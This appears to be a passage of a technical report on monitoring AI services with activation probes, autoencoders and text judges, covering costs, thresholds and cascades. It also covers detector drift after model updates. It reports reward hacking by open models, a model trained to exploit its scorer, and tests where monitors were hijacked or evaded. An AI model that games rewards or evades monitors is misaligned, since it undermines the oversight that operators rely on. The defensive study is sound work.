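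Labelled test data may be easier to share than rules. Zenity Labs has released its software for training classifiers on activations and a benchmark of 18 open datasets, which range from harmless text to prompt injections in code, email and tools. A company that copies someone else's rule can test it on such a benchmark before trying it on live traffic.

### Ready-made concepts from autoencoders and neurons

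GAVEL needs example sentences for every element, but a sparse autoencoder finds its features without labels. An analyst could search the descriptions of tens of thousands of features for "requests for passwords" and use the best match in a rule. Customers of Goodfire's Ember service built classifiers this way, and *GateWatch* evaluates simple rules over such features.

Running an autoencoder slows the model moderately. Blum and colleagues measured one that slowed it several times as much as GAVEL's network does. Training an autoencoder takes a lot of compute, but for some open models, such as Gemma, anyone can use autoencoders that researchers have already published.

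A more serious problem is that the feature an analyst needs may not exist. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test audit of a model that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. The autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting the scoring system, and it didn't reliably help automated auditors work out why the model behaved this way. A security team could likewise find features for invoices, email addresses and attachments but none for "following a stranger's instructions".

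The descriptions can mislead as well. People or language models usually write them after looking at the texts that activate a feature most strongly, so a description may leave out texts that activate it more weakly. An analyst should test a feature on labelled traffic before trusting its description.

Single neurons may provide named concepts with less computation, since the model already computes them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the neurons in a model's feed-forward networks are active on few inputs and that short descriptions can capture what they do. Some neurons have more than one function. For example, one responds mainly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes. A rule that used such a neuron would sometimes fire for the wrong reason. The work is too recent to show whether neurons are a good basis for security rules.

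### Reading activations as text

The Anthropic tool that found signs of unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 is a natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models, both initially copies of the monitored one. The first receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The second reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the error small:

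error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. A perfect reconstruction would explain all of the variation between activations, and a second model that always output the average activation would explain none of it. The autoencoders in the paper explained 60 to 80 percent of the variation.

The descriptions are most useful to a rule writer for deciding which concept to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian, and before the prompt contained an obvious clue. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. A security team could similarly read the descriptions generated for a missed attack, then write example sentences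 for any concept that kept appearing.

Describing the activation at every token is too expensive. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every activation in a 10,000-token conversation would take 5 million tokens, or $75 at the $15 per million that Moonshot charges for Kimi K3's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider a conversation of roughly this length the practical limit. In their tests for evaluation awareness, they described only 50 tokens per transcript, which would cost about 38 cents at the same price. But in the blackmail test, sampling often missed the short passage in which the model openly said that it suspected a test.

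Training an autoencoder for a medium-sized model is affordable. The main training stage for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, which costs about $1,700 at $3 per GPU per hour. Anthropic has published its training code and trained autoencoders for several open models.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. The researchers checked claims about the input text and found that the general theme was usually right but the details were often wrong. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text didn't mention. A claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several neighbouring tokens. No one can check claims about the model's own beliefs this way, and the describing model may add conclusions that the activation doesn't contain. A linear probe is much less prone to this error, so it makes sense to use the descriptions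 to find a concept, then build and test an ordinary detector for it.

A future version might skip the example sentences. Because the second model turns text into activations, researchers could train it to produce a probe from a written description. In an early experiment, researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in a description, converted both versions into activations and used the difference to steer Claude's rhyme, which worked about half the time.

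### The case for a plain-language policy

All this work may be unnecessary if a text monitor can follow written instructions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model released in October 2025, takes a policy and a text to judge, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A company could write: "Flag messages that impersonate an organisation and ask for a password. Allow test messages from our own security team." It can change the policy by editing a sentence. The same policy works for any monitored model, including closed ones, and nothing needs retraining when that model changes.

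Such a policy can also express distinctions that GAVEL's elements don't cover. The second sentence of the example depends on who is asking, and the company can state that in the text it gives the monitor. An activation rule would need to get that fact from another system, as Hurd proposed.

GAVEL's tests support the case for monitoring text. The researchers asked GPT-4 to find the nine kinds of misuse, with and without the definitions behind GAVEL's rules. With the definitions, it caught 94 percent of the harmful conversations on average, the same as GAVEL. Without them, it caught 92 percent and flagged almost no harmless ones. On elections, it flagged 30 percent of the harmless conversations with the definitions and none without them, which is further evidence that the election rule is too broad as written.

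The results changed when the researchers disguised the harmful conversations. In the misdirection test, they surrounded the harmful text with harmless chatter. In the hijacking test, they added instructions for the monitor to ignore its task. In the evasion test, they told the model that someone was watching and that it should avoid detection. The table shows the average percentage of harmful conversations caught across the nine categories.

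| Monitor | No disguise | Misdirection | Hijacking | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 94 | 94 | 94 | 95 |
| GPT-4 with the rule definitions | 94 | 23 | 56 | 84 |

GAVEL's design gives it an advantage in the first two tests. Chatter can't remove an element from the list once GAVEL has detected it, and its small network can't obey instructions. But keeping every detected element should also cause false alarms in long harmless conversations, where unrelated elements are more likely to meet a rule's condition, and these tests measured only detection. GPT-4 is also an old model. A company could use a newer judge and give it long conversations in short sections, which should reduce the effect of the chatter.

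GAVEL also did better than GPT-4 in the medical advertising test, where the monitored model had instructions to promote a service while appearing to give impartial advice. GAVEL caught 73 percent of these conversations and GPT-4 caught 24 percent, with false positive rates of 1 percent and zero respectively. On tax scams disguised to evade detection, however, GPT-4 caught 91 percent and GAVEL caught 71 percent.

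Readable rules don't require activations either. *Detecting GenAI Threats at Scale with YARA-Like Semantic Rules* (Nabeel, 2026) presents an open-source library from Palo Alto Networks that applies such rules to the meaning of a text. It can screen millions of web addresses a day for prompt injections and other threats, and costs almost 99 percent less than sending everything to a language model.

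For most teams, a written policy is the better place to start, because they can have it running the same day and learn from real cases what they want to prohibit. They can then use the cases it misses to decide which concepts are worth building into an activation detector. If the policy works well but is too expensive to run on all traffic, they can use its verdicts as labels to train a probe, after checking a sample by hand.

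## Thresholds, false alarms and the cost of review

A detector can do well on labelled examples and still produce more alerts than reviewers can read. Harmful requests are rare on most services, so even a small false positive rate on harmless traffic produces many more false alarms than correct alerts.

### A million sessions and a hundred attacks

Suppose a service handles a million sessions a day, 100 of them malicious. Its detector catches 93 percent of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 5.5 percent of the harmless ones. The day's alerts are:

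true alerts = 100 × 0.93 = 93

false alerts = 999,900 × 0.055 ≈ 54,995

Only one alert in 592 is real. If a reviewer needs five minutes per alert, the day's queue takes about 4,600 hours, a full shift for 574 people. At an assumed $60 an hour, each alert costs $5 to review and the queue costs $275,000. A reviewer who has dismissed several hundred harmless alerts may well dismiss the real one too.

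Bayes' rule shows how good the detector would have to be:

odds that an alert is real = odds before the alert × (share of harmful cases caught ÷ share of harmless cases flagged)

Before an alert, the odds that a session is harmful are 1 to 9,999. An alert multiplies those odds by the catch rate divided by the false alarm rate (0.93 ÷ 0.055, or about 17), which raises them to 1 to 591. For half the alerts to be real, an alert would have to multiply the odds by about 10,000. At the same catch rate, the detector could then flag only about one harmless session in 11,000.

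The same detector can be excellent where the harmful behaviour is common:

| Share of sessions that are harmful | True alerts per million | False alerts per million | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 93 | 54,995 | 0.17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 930 | 54,945 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,300 | 54,450 | 15% |
| 1 in 2 | 465,000 | 27,500 | 94% |

The last row is realistic for some uses. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three leading open-weight models, including Kimi K3, cheated in 50 to 96 percent of their attempts at three sets of agent tasks. The cheating included copying remembered solutions and reasoning about hidden tests. A developer who monitors training for this kind of cheating can act on nearly every alert, by pausing a run or repairing a task that invites it, but a chat service looking for 100 attackers in a million sessions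 can't.

AUROC, the usual summary of a detector's quality, is a poor guide to false alarms in a live service because it gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100 percent. Nine-tenths of that range is above 10 percent, where few services could operate. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, measured the area under the curve only between false positive rates of 0.1 and 10 percent. They used a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1 to 1 percent counts as much as the range from 1 to 10 percent. This measure is more useful for a live service, although even a rate of 0.1 percent means 1,000 false alerts per million harmless sessions.

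A detector's false alarm rate also depends on the unit it is measured over. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless tool calls, and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 4.9 percent of harmless sessions of 50 calls. A team comparing two detectors has to check whether each rate refers to a call, a message or a whole session.

### Adding a second reader

The usual remedy is to have a language model read the flagged sessions before a person does. Assume this model keeps 90 percent of the real alerts and 1 percent of the false ones, and costs 4 cents per session, about what Xu and colleagues paid for frontier models. The person then receives 84 real alerts and 550 false ones, so one alert in eight is now real.

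| | Alerts for people | Real ones among them | Cost of the judge | Cost of human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 55,088 | 93 | none | $275,000 |
| With a judge that keeps 1% of false alerts | 634 | 84 | $2,200 | $3,200 |
| With a judge that keeps 14% of false alerts | 7,783 | 84 | $2,200 | $39,000 |

The 1 percent rate is the weakest of these assumptions. A team might measure it on ordinary traffic, but the only harmless sessions the judge reads are those the detector has flagged, and many of these resemble attacks. The table's last row instead uses 14 percent, the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged short look-alikes, and human review becomes 12 times as expensive. A team should therefore test its judge on sessions that its own detector has flagged.

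The judge also misses nine of the 93 attacks that the detector caught, and it can't recover the seven that the detector missed. The alternative is to have the judge read all million sessions, which would cost $40,000 a day but might catch some of those seven.

### Setting two thresholds

This arrangement is called a cascade. In its simplest form, the monitor that uses less compute clears every input that scores below a single threshold and sends the rest to the monitor that uses more. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. Their cascade clears a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, classifies it as an attack if the score is above the upper one, and sends it to a language model only if the score falls between the two.

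Suppose the scores in the million-session example fall as follows:

| Probe score | Malicious sessions | Harmless sessions | What the service does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | 7 | 944,905 | Lets the session continue |
| 0.30 to 0.98 | 63 | 54,985 | Asks the judge |
| Above 0.98 | 30 | 10 | Blocks at once |

The lower threshold accounts for almost all the reduction in review, because it keeps 944,912 sessions from going to the judge. The upper threshold removes only 40 more, but the service can block those immediately, and the judge cannot wrongly dismiss any of the 30 real attacks among them. With the same judge as before, the cascade stops about 87 attacks in total instead of 84. However, ten harmless users lose their sessions without review.

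Engineers could centre the uncertain band on the probe's ordinary threshold and widen it equally on both sides. Kramár and colleagues tried this and judged it simple but not the best method, because errors on the two sides aren't equally serious. In their better method, engineers try every pair of thresholds on labelled validation data. Each pair gives an error rate and a cost, which depends on how often the cascade consults the language model. The engineers discard any pair that another pair beats on both measures and choose from the rest according to their budget.

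With limited data, the remaining pairs don't cover every rate of consulting the model. The service might consult it on 2 percent of prompts with one pair and 6 percent with the next, when the budget allows 4 percent. It can average 4 percent by using the first pair for a random half of its traffic and the second pair for the other half. An attacker who repeats a prompt may then get different results, which makes the thresholds a little harder to map but also gives the attacker a second chance to get the prompt through.

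### What a false alarm is worth

Choosing between pairs of thresholds requires a price for each kind of error. Kramár and colleagues set theirs with a weighted average:

weighted error = sum of (weight × error rate) ÷ sum of weights

Flagging ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, missing an attack 5, and flagging a harmless security question 2. So Google was willing to inconvenience some people who ask about hacking for good reasons, but it wanted to almost never treat an ordinary coding request as an attack.

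The weights apply to percentages, and a percentage point can stand for very different numbers of sessions. In the example, one point of false positives is 10,000 alerts, while one point of misses is a single attack. With weights of 50 and 5, one point of false positives counts as much as ten points of misses, so 10,000 false alarms are as bad as ten missed attacks, or 1,000 per attack. At $5 per alert, a team with these weights would spend up to $5,000 on review to catch one more attack. If attacks were 100 times rarer, it would spend up to $500,000 with the same weights.

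A team can work in the other direction and derive the weights from its own costs:

weight of a false alarm ÷ weight of a miss = (harmless sessions × cost of a false alarm) ÷ (harmful sessions × cost of a miss)

For example, a service that expects a successful attack to cost $50,000 should use a ratio of about 1 to 1 with this traffic and accept many more alerts than it would with Google's weights. The cost of a missed attack is usually a guess, but writing it down lets managers debate that guess rather than a threshold of 0.30.

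The Gemini study set its thresholds using validation data that contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks. The weight of 2 therefore affected the final test scores but none of the thresholds. Because the data had no long prompts, it also couldn't be used to correct a threshold that was wrong for them, which helps explain why one of the probes flagged 82 percent of ordinary long prompts.

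The final scores also don't fit the stated weights. The published overall error for Gemini 2.5 Flash is 2.04 percent, but its nine separate error rates average 3.14 percent with the stated weights. They average 2.04 percent if a missed attack has a weight of 2 instead of 5. The other methods' scores also fit the lower weight, apart from rounding. With a weight of 5, Flash would still rank first, but Gemini 2.5 Pro would fall from second place to fourth because it missed more attacks. Readers who want to give misses more weight than the published scores do will need to use the separate rates.

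### How much a cascade saved on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues combined their selected probe with each of three Gemini models in a cascade, in which the probe passes some prompts to the language model to judge. A cascade could miss fewer attacks than the language model alone while consulting it on fewer than 10 percent of prompts. At one setting, the probe passed 8 percent of prompts to Flash, and the overall error was lower than for the probe or Flash alone.

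They also report that the probe and Flash together had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. This must be a different setting from the one that consults Flash on 8 percent of prompts. If prompts are of similar length, consulting Flash on 8 percent of them costs about a twelfth as much as using Flash alone, and a fiftieth of the cost covers no more than about 2 percent. The probe adds little to the total, since it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model.

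In each cascade, referring more prompts to the language model raised the error beyond a certain point, because the probe was right about some prompts that the language model got wrong. At every budget, the cascade with Flash did better than the one with the more expensive Pro, even though the calculation left out the cost of Pro's written reasoning.

The savings are much more certain than the gains in accuracy. The error bars were wide and overlapped at most settings, so the ranking of the cascades could change with a different set of test prompts. The cost also depends on traffic. A service for security professionals would send many more prompts to the judge than a general chat assistant, because more of its harmless prompts resemble attacks.

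### Anthropic's cheaper monitors

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers were separate language models that checked prompts and answers. The version that Sharma and colleagues described in 2025 added 23.7 percent to the cost of running Claude and raised the share of live traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million sessions.

Later that year, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for ways to reuse the main model's computation. They trained several monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The test set included 2,500 prompts that paid testers had used to get harmful answers from Claude. A moving-average probe performed better than a separate classifier that used 2 percent as much compute as the main model, but worse than one that used 9 percent. A probe that averaged all tokens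 equally performed worse than the smallest classifier, which used 0.6 percent.

They also retrained only the last layer of the main model as a classifier. This monitor was about as good as a separate classifier that used 25 percent as much compute as the main model. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement.

For a cascade, they calculated the cost as:

total cost = cost of first stage + share of harmless prompts passed on × cost of second stage

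The compute estimate excludes harmful prompts because they are too rare to affect the total. The second stage was a full-sized classifier that used as much compute as the main model. A cascade with either the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as its first stage used less than a tenth of the compute of the full-sized classifier alone, with no significant loss of accuracy.

The formula shows why the weaker monitor can be the better first stage. The next table assumes that the monitors together use at most 5 percent as much compute as the main model. Anthropic keeps its models' architecture secret, so the study gives illustrative compute figures for the probes and the retrained layer.

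| First stage | Its cost, as a share of the main model's | Harmless prompts that the second stage can afford to read |
|---|---|---|
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| Probe on an appended instruction | 3% | 2% |
| Retrained last layer | 4.25% | 0.75% |

The retrained layer makes fewer mistakes, but it uses most of the budget, so the second stage can read only a little. In the study, the moving-average probe was the best first stage below 5 percent.

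Some cascades slightly outperformed the full-sized classifier on its own, as on Gemini. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute this to the two stages making different errors, with the probe clearing many harmless prompts that the second stage would have flagged by mistake. They warn that the gain might disappear under attack. Nobody had tried to fool these monitors, and a prompt that gets past the probe never reaches the stronger classifier.

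*Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (January 2026), describes Anthropic's next system, which puts a probe in front of stronger classifiers and did face such attackers. The system needs one-fortieth of the computation of a text classifier that reads every exchange in full, and it refuses 0.05 percent of live traffic, or 500 refusals in the million-session example. A service can refuse that few automatically, without human review, and let wrongly refused users rephrase.

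Other developers may not be able to match that rate, because it depends partly on the subject. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) notes that Anthropic's system guards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Google took on the harder problem of cyberattacks. Few customers have an innocent reason to ask how to culture a dangerous pathogen, so a detector for these weapons has fewer harmless requests to mistake for harmful ones than a detector for cyberattacks.

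### When the monitor is the smallest cost

Goodfire began offering monitors for Kimi K3 on Baseten in October 2026. They cost $185 per million exchanges, compared with $5,420 for one text monitor and about $200,000 for another. They add less than 2 percent to response times.

Two pairs of rates have been reported for these monitors. In the pair used in the million-session example, the monitor catches 93 percent of harmful cases and flags 5.5 percent of harmless ones. In the other pair, the rates are 94 percent and 8.7 percent. The difference could come from running the same detector at two thresholds, since both rates are higher in the second pair, or from testing on different data. If only the threshold differs, the first setting is far better for rare attacks. Moving to the second would catch one more attack in a million sessions and add 32,000 false alarms, which would cost $160,000 to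 review by hand.

The price of the monitor hardly matters next to such sums. If people review every alert, the $5,420 text monitor pays for itself by raising 1,050 fewer false alarms per million exchanges, a difference of about 0.1 percentage points in the false positive rate. If a judge screens the alerts first, a false alarm costs only about 9 cents (4 cents for the judge plus a 1 percent chance of a $5 human review). Even a text monitor with no false alarms would then save only about $5,000, slightly less than the difference in price. A team therefore has to compare the costs of whole pipelines, including human review.

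The claimed savings also depend on whether the company has to pay to compute the activations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025) found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models with a millionth of the computation. That figure excludes the computation that produces the activations, which is fair when the probe runs during the model's own pass. A company that uses a proxy model must also pay for the proxy's pass, roughly $130 per million calls by the earlier estimate. Its monitoring is still about 300 times cheaper than using a frontier model as judge. Recomputing activations from saved text would cost about $4,800 for a million sessions of 10,000 tokens, nearly as much as the cheaper text monitor.

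A judge that is cheap per transcript can still be expensive at high volume. Goodfire cites an Anthropic investigation of security incidents that covered 481 million transcripts. At 4 cents per transcript, having a judge read them all would cost $19 million, and many were probably long enough to cost more. If a probe sent only 5.5 percent of them to the judge, it would read 26 million transcripts for about $1 million.

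### Attacks that drop out along the way

Every stage that removes false alarms also removes some real attacks, so the first stage's catch rate alone is not enough to tell how many attacks reach a person. In the example, the first stage catches 93 percent of attacks, and 84 percent remain after the judge. If reviewers then recognise four out of five of those, 67 percent of all attacks are identified.

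*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* criticises the monitoring figures published by Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks by its own agents, but not how many of those attacks survive the later filters and reach human review. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything that employees flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. The paper proposes that companies publish the share of synthetic attacks that the whole pipeline sends to a human.

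A cascade also provides no information about the cases its first stage clears. OpenAI uses probes as the first screening layer for its own agents, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI still sends a random 5 percent of the activity the probes clear to the next layer.

In the million-session example, a 5 percent sample would add 47,000 sessions to the judge's 55,000 and nearly double the cost of running the judge. The sample would contain an average of 0.35 of the seven attacks missed each day, or about ten over a month, which is enough for a rough estimate of how many attacks the probe misses.

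### Working back from the reviewers

Teams can choose a threshold based on how many alerts their reviewers can handle, though they often choose it from test results and discover the workload later. Three reviewers who each handle 96 alerts a day can read 288. If the service has a million sessions a day, the whole pipeline can flag no more than 0.029 percent of them. With a judge that removes 99 percent of false alarms, the probe can flag about 2 percent, so the 5.5 percent in the example is too much for this team. The engineers would set the lower threshold so that 2 percent of the probe's scores on harmless traffic lie above it. They would then measure how many attacks the probe still catches at that threshold and use the result to decide whether to hire a fourth reviewer.

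Measuring a very low false-alarm rate takes many harmless sessions. If a pipeline raises no false alarms on 3,000 of them, its true rate could still be as high as 0.1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That would mean 1,000 false alarms a day, more than three times what the reviewers can handle. To rule out a rate above 0.03 percent, the team needs about 10,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms, or a larger sample if any occur.

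Reviewers can also look at accounts instead of single sessions, since an attacker rarely stops after one attempt. Suppose the service alerts them only when the detector has flagged at least 10 of an account's last 20 sessions. With a false positive rate of 5.5 percent, a harmless account would average about one flag in 20 sessions, and its chance of reaching 10 flags would be about one in 36 million. An account that had sent 20 harmful requests would have about 19 flags.

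Some harmless users trigger far more false alarms than others, whereas this calculation assumes that false alarms are spread among them at random. A company that tests its clients' defences, for example, would trigger a cyberattack detector all day, so its account would be at the top of the review queue every morning. A reviewer can settle that case once by confirming what the company does and giving its account a higher threshold. If the queue listed single sessions instead of accounts, reviewers would face the same question hundreds of times. Account-level review doesn't help with a hijacked agent, though, because the account belongs to the victim and the attacker may need only one session.

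## Keeping detectors valid as models and traffic change

A probe's weights are meaningful only for the model whose activations it was trained on. A model's training starts from random weights, so two models that both represent phishing will use different directions for it. This is why standard probes failed when Bakker and Louizos moved them from one model to another. A model trained from scratch therefore needs new detectors.

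Updates to an existing model are harder to plan for. An old detector may keep working, fail outright, or keep ranking prompts correctly while raising far more false alarms.

### Why a good ranking can hide a bad threshold

Suppose a detector's scores on harmless prompts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The team sets the threshold at 2.33, which 1 percent of harmless prompts exceed. An update then adds 1.3 to every score. The ranking of harmful and harmless prompts stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change. But the threshold is now only 1.03 standard deviations above the new average for harmless prompts, and 15 percent of them exceed it.

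In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probe thresholds at a false positive rate of 1 percent, then ran the same probes on updated versions of open models. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, or from about 10,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts to 151,000. AUROC moved by less than 0.006 in every test, so a team that checked only AUROC would have missed these changes.

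Eight of the ten increases came from the first nine tests. The later tests used different kinds of updates and a different prompt format, so the results don't show which change mattered. When Shire and Kim rescored stored harmless prompts on the updated model and moved the threshold, the average false positive rate returned to within 4 percent of its target.

### Compression, fine-tuning and new releases

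Resetting a threshold can't repair a probe that no longer separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested whether updates cause this failure, using four kinds of probe on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The updates included compressing the model to lower precision and fine-tuning it with LoRA, a common method that trains small extra matrices alongside the original weights. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop and a probe with an AUROC below 0.70 as unusable.

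| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes with a large drop | Probes unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA on a compressed model | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The damage also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all the updates, 57 percent of probes for private data had a large drop in performance, compared with 36 percent of probes for harmful requests and 8 percent of those that separated unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording. In a smaller check, retraining on the updated model's activations recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost performance. The updated model still held the information, but along a different direction from the one the old probe used.

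These percentages are a rough guide at best. Bakker and Louizos followed Duan's procedure for the unsafe and similar-sounding requests and found larger losses. After fine-tuning on only 256 or 512 examples, standard probes lost 5 to 8 points of AUROC (on a 100-point scale) on Qwen2.5 7B and 8 to 10 on the 3B version. Their anchor-based probes lost about 1 point or less on the larger model and 3 to 4 on the smaller one. Both studies also included fixed layers that a team might not have chosen for a detector.

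Probes can keep working after much larger updates. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a version trained on another model's written reasoning. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by no more than 0.027 on the main test set.

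Geometry explains part of this result. If two groups of activations form equal round clouds and the direction between them rotates by an angle θ, an old probe keeps this share of the separation:

share kept = cos θ

At 30 degrees that is 87 percent. The probes kept slightly more on the reasoning models, 88 to 98 percent, probably because some of the rotation was in directions that the probes ignore. But at the same threshold, the same probes flagged 38 to 68 percent of harmless prompts that merely sounded dangerous, compared with 29 to 42 percent on the base models.

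The evidence on how reinforcement learning affects detectors is mixed. In a preliminary check of the models available, Tsatsos found that it had barely changed the activations. But *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that a fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half the loss.

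Whether a probe still works after a model update may also depend on which token it reads. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for a text's authorship transferred between base and final models with little loss when they read the text itself, but only partly when they read the position where the model forms its answer. A detector that reads only the last token before the answer may therefore need closer checking after an update.

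A new system prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged but alters the activations at every later token, because those tokens attend to the prompt. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) measured activations for the same material under different prompts and found that the size of the change depended on the prompts and was larger in deeper layers. The paper didn't test security probes, so a team that rewrites its system prompt should rescore its harmless examples before relying on its old thresholds.

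### Whether frozen layers protect a detector

According to *Glass-Box Security*, Hurd said some of this work can be avoided. He said fine-tuning normally freezes the first 90 percent of layers and trains only the last 10 percent, so detectors attached to the frozen layers still work without changes.

A layer's activations depend only on the input tokens and the weights up to that layer. If a team freezes the first 29 of 32 layers during fine-tuning, the same text produces the same vector at layer 11 before and after, apart from rounding.

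The premise that developers freeze the early layers doesn't hold for the updates in these studies. Duan found that LoRA weakened probes at most of the depths tested, from the fourth layer to the 24th. Tsatsos found rotation at every layer of every network, so the early layers can't have been frozen. Hurd gave no figures on how often teams freeze layers, and there seems to be no published survey.

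LoRA may cause some confusion here, because it freezes all the original weights and still changes the activations. For an input x, it replaces the output Wx with:

output = Wx + BAx

W is the frozen table of weights, and A and B are the small trained matrices. With a width of 4,096 and the 16-row matrices that both Duan and Bakker and Louizos used, A and B hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent of the 16.8 million in W. Adding them to an early layer changes the input to every later layer.

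A company that fine-tunes its own model can freeze the layers below its detectors, though this leaves fewer layers to train for the new task. It can check that this worked by running 100 prompts through the old and new versions and comparing the vectors at each detector's layer. A company that receives finished updates from a developer can't choose which layers to freeze.

### When the traffic changes

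A detector can also fail when the traffic changes but the model doesn't. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), Zenity measured how much a test can overstate a detector's performance on unfamiliar traffic. The study used 105,000 prompts, 47 percent of them malicious, from 18 public datasets. The detector was a logistic regression on Llama 3.1 8B's last-layer activations at the last token of the user's message.

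In the usual test, which trains on a random part of every dataset and tests on the rest, AUROC was 0.996. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, it fell to 0.912. This means the chance that a random harmless prompt scores higher than a random malicious one rose from one in 250 to one in 11.

The difference was much larger for some datasets than for others. The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little.

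| Dataset | Accuracy when training included the dataset | Accuracy when training left it out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The Enron row covers ordinary company emails. The classifier flagged fewer than 1 percent of them when it had trained on other emails from the same collection, and 17 percent when it hadn't. A company that extends a chat assistant to read email could see a similar jump in flags on the first day.

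Several of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could label their examples correctly just by recognising the source. A second classifier identified the source dataset from the same activations with 89 percent accuracy. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and removing the directions that identified datasets, but none raised detection accuracy by even one percentage point.

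Changing the model altered the results unpredictably, so a team can't assume that a detector refitted on a new model will keep the old one's strengths. With the same method and data, the classifier caught 98.9 percent of one set of attacks on agents when it used activations from Llama 3.1 8B, and none of them when it used activations from Qwen 3.5 2B.

Zenity Labs' *Looking Inside* concludes that the classifier raises too many false alarms to work alone and should be part of a cascade. A whole dataset left out of training is still an easier test than live traffic if it resembles the training datasets. This test also doesn't measure how well the classifier detects attackers who adapt to it.

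Text monitors have similar trouble. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) set the thresholds of several text detectors on harmless prompts from one source, and the detectors then missed 69 to 97 percent of the hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a filter based on text similarity flagged none of the replies used to set its threshold, but with new request templates and document formats, it flagged 8 percent of harmless replies from one model and 36 percent from another.

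### A procedure for each release

The labelled text is the most valuable thing to keep, because the team can use it to rebuild a detector's weights for any model. The team should store each example with its system prompt, tool results and source, so that engineers can reproduce the input and leave out whole sources in tests. The set should include very long prompts, because several of the Gemini probes failed on them.

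Labels for prompts carry over to a new model, but a detector that judges answers needs new labels at each release because the new model writes different answers. Its performance may also drop more after an update. In a small comparison by Duan, probes on answers lost 0.08 of AUROC after an update, while probes on prompts lost 0.03.

When a new version of the model arrives, engineers run the stored examples through it, choose the layer again, refit each probe and test it on sources left out of training. Readable rules like GAVEL's can stay as they are, but the detectors for their elements need to go through the same steps.

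If a team has lost its labelled examples, it may still be able to repair an old probe. Duan ran unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions of a model and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. In one set of tests, this repaired all 111 damaged probes, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUROC or reached 0.70. Shire and Kim found that such maps often left the false positive rate far from its target, so the team would still have to reset the threshold.

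The team should set thresholds using recent harmless traffic, not the training examples. If the target false positive rate is 0.1 percent and the sample is 100,000 conversations, the true rate is probably between 0.08 and 0.12 percent. The team should reset the thresholds whenever the system prompt, the precision or the product changes, even if the model doesn't. Between resets, it can run an alarm that takes little compute. Shire and Kim estimated the new false positive rate from the mean and spread of scores on stored harmless prompts. In their first set of tests, this method caught 92 percent of the harmful shifts and cleared 90 percent of the rest.

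Every alert should record the versions of the model, any adapter, the system prompt, the detector and the threshold. An analyst can then see whether a sudden rise in alerts came from attackers or from a change engineers made to the system. Scores from different versions aren't comparable, so a rule that counts an account's flags over its last 20 sessions may give misleading results when those sessions span a version change.

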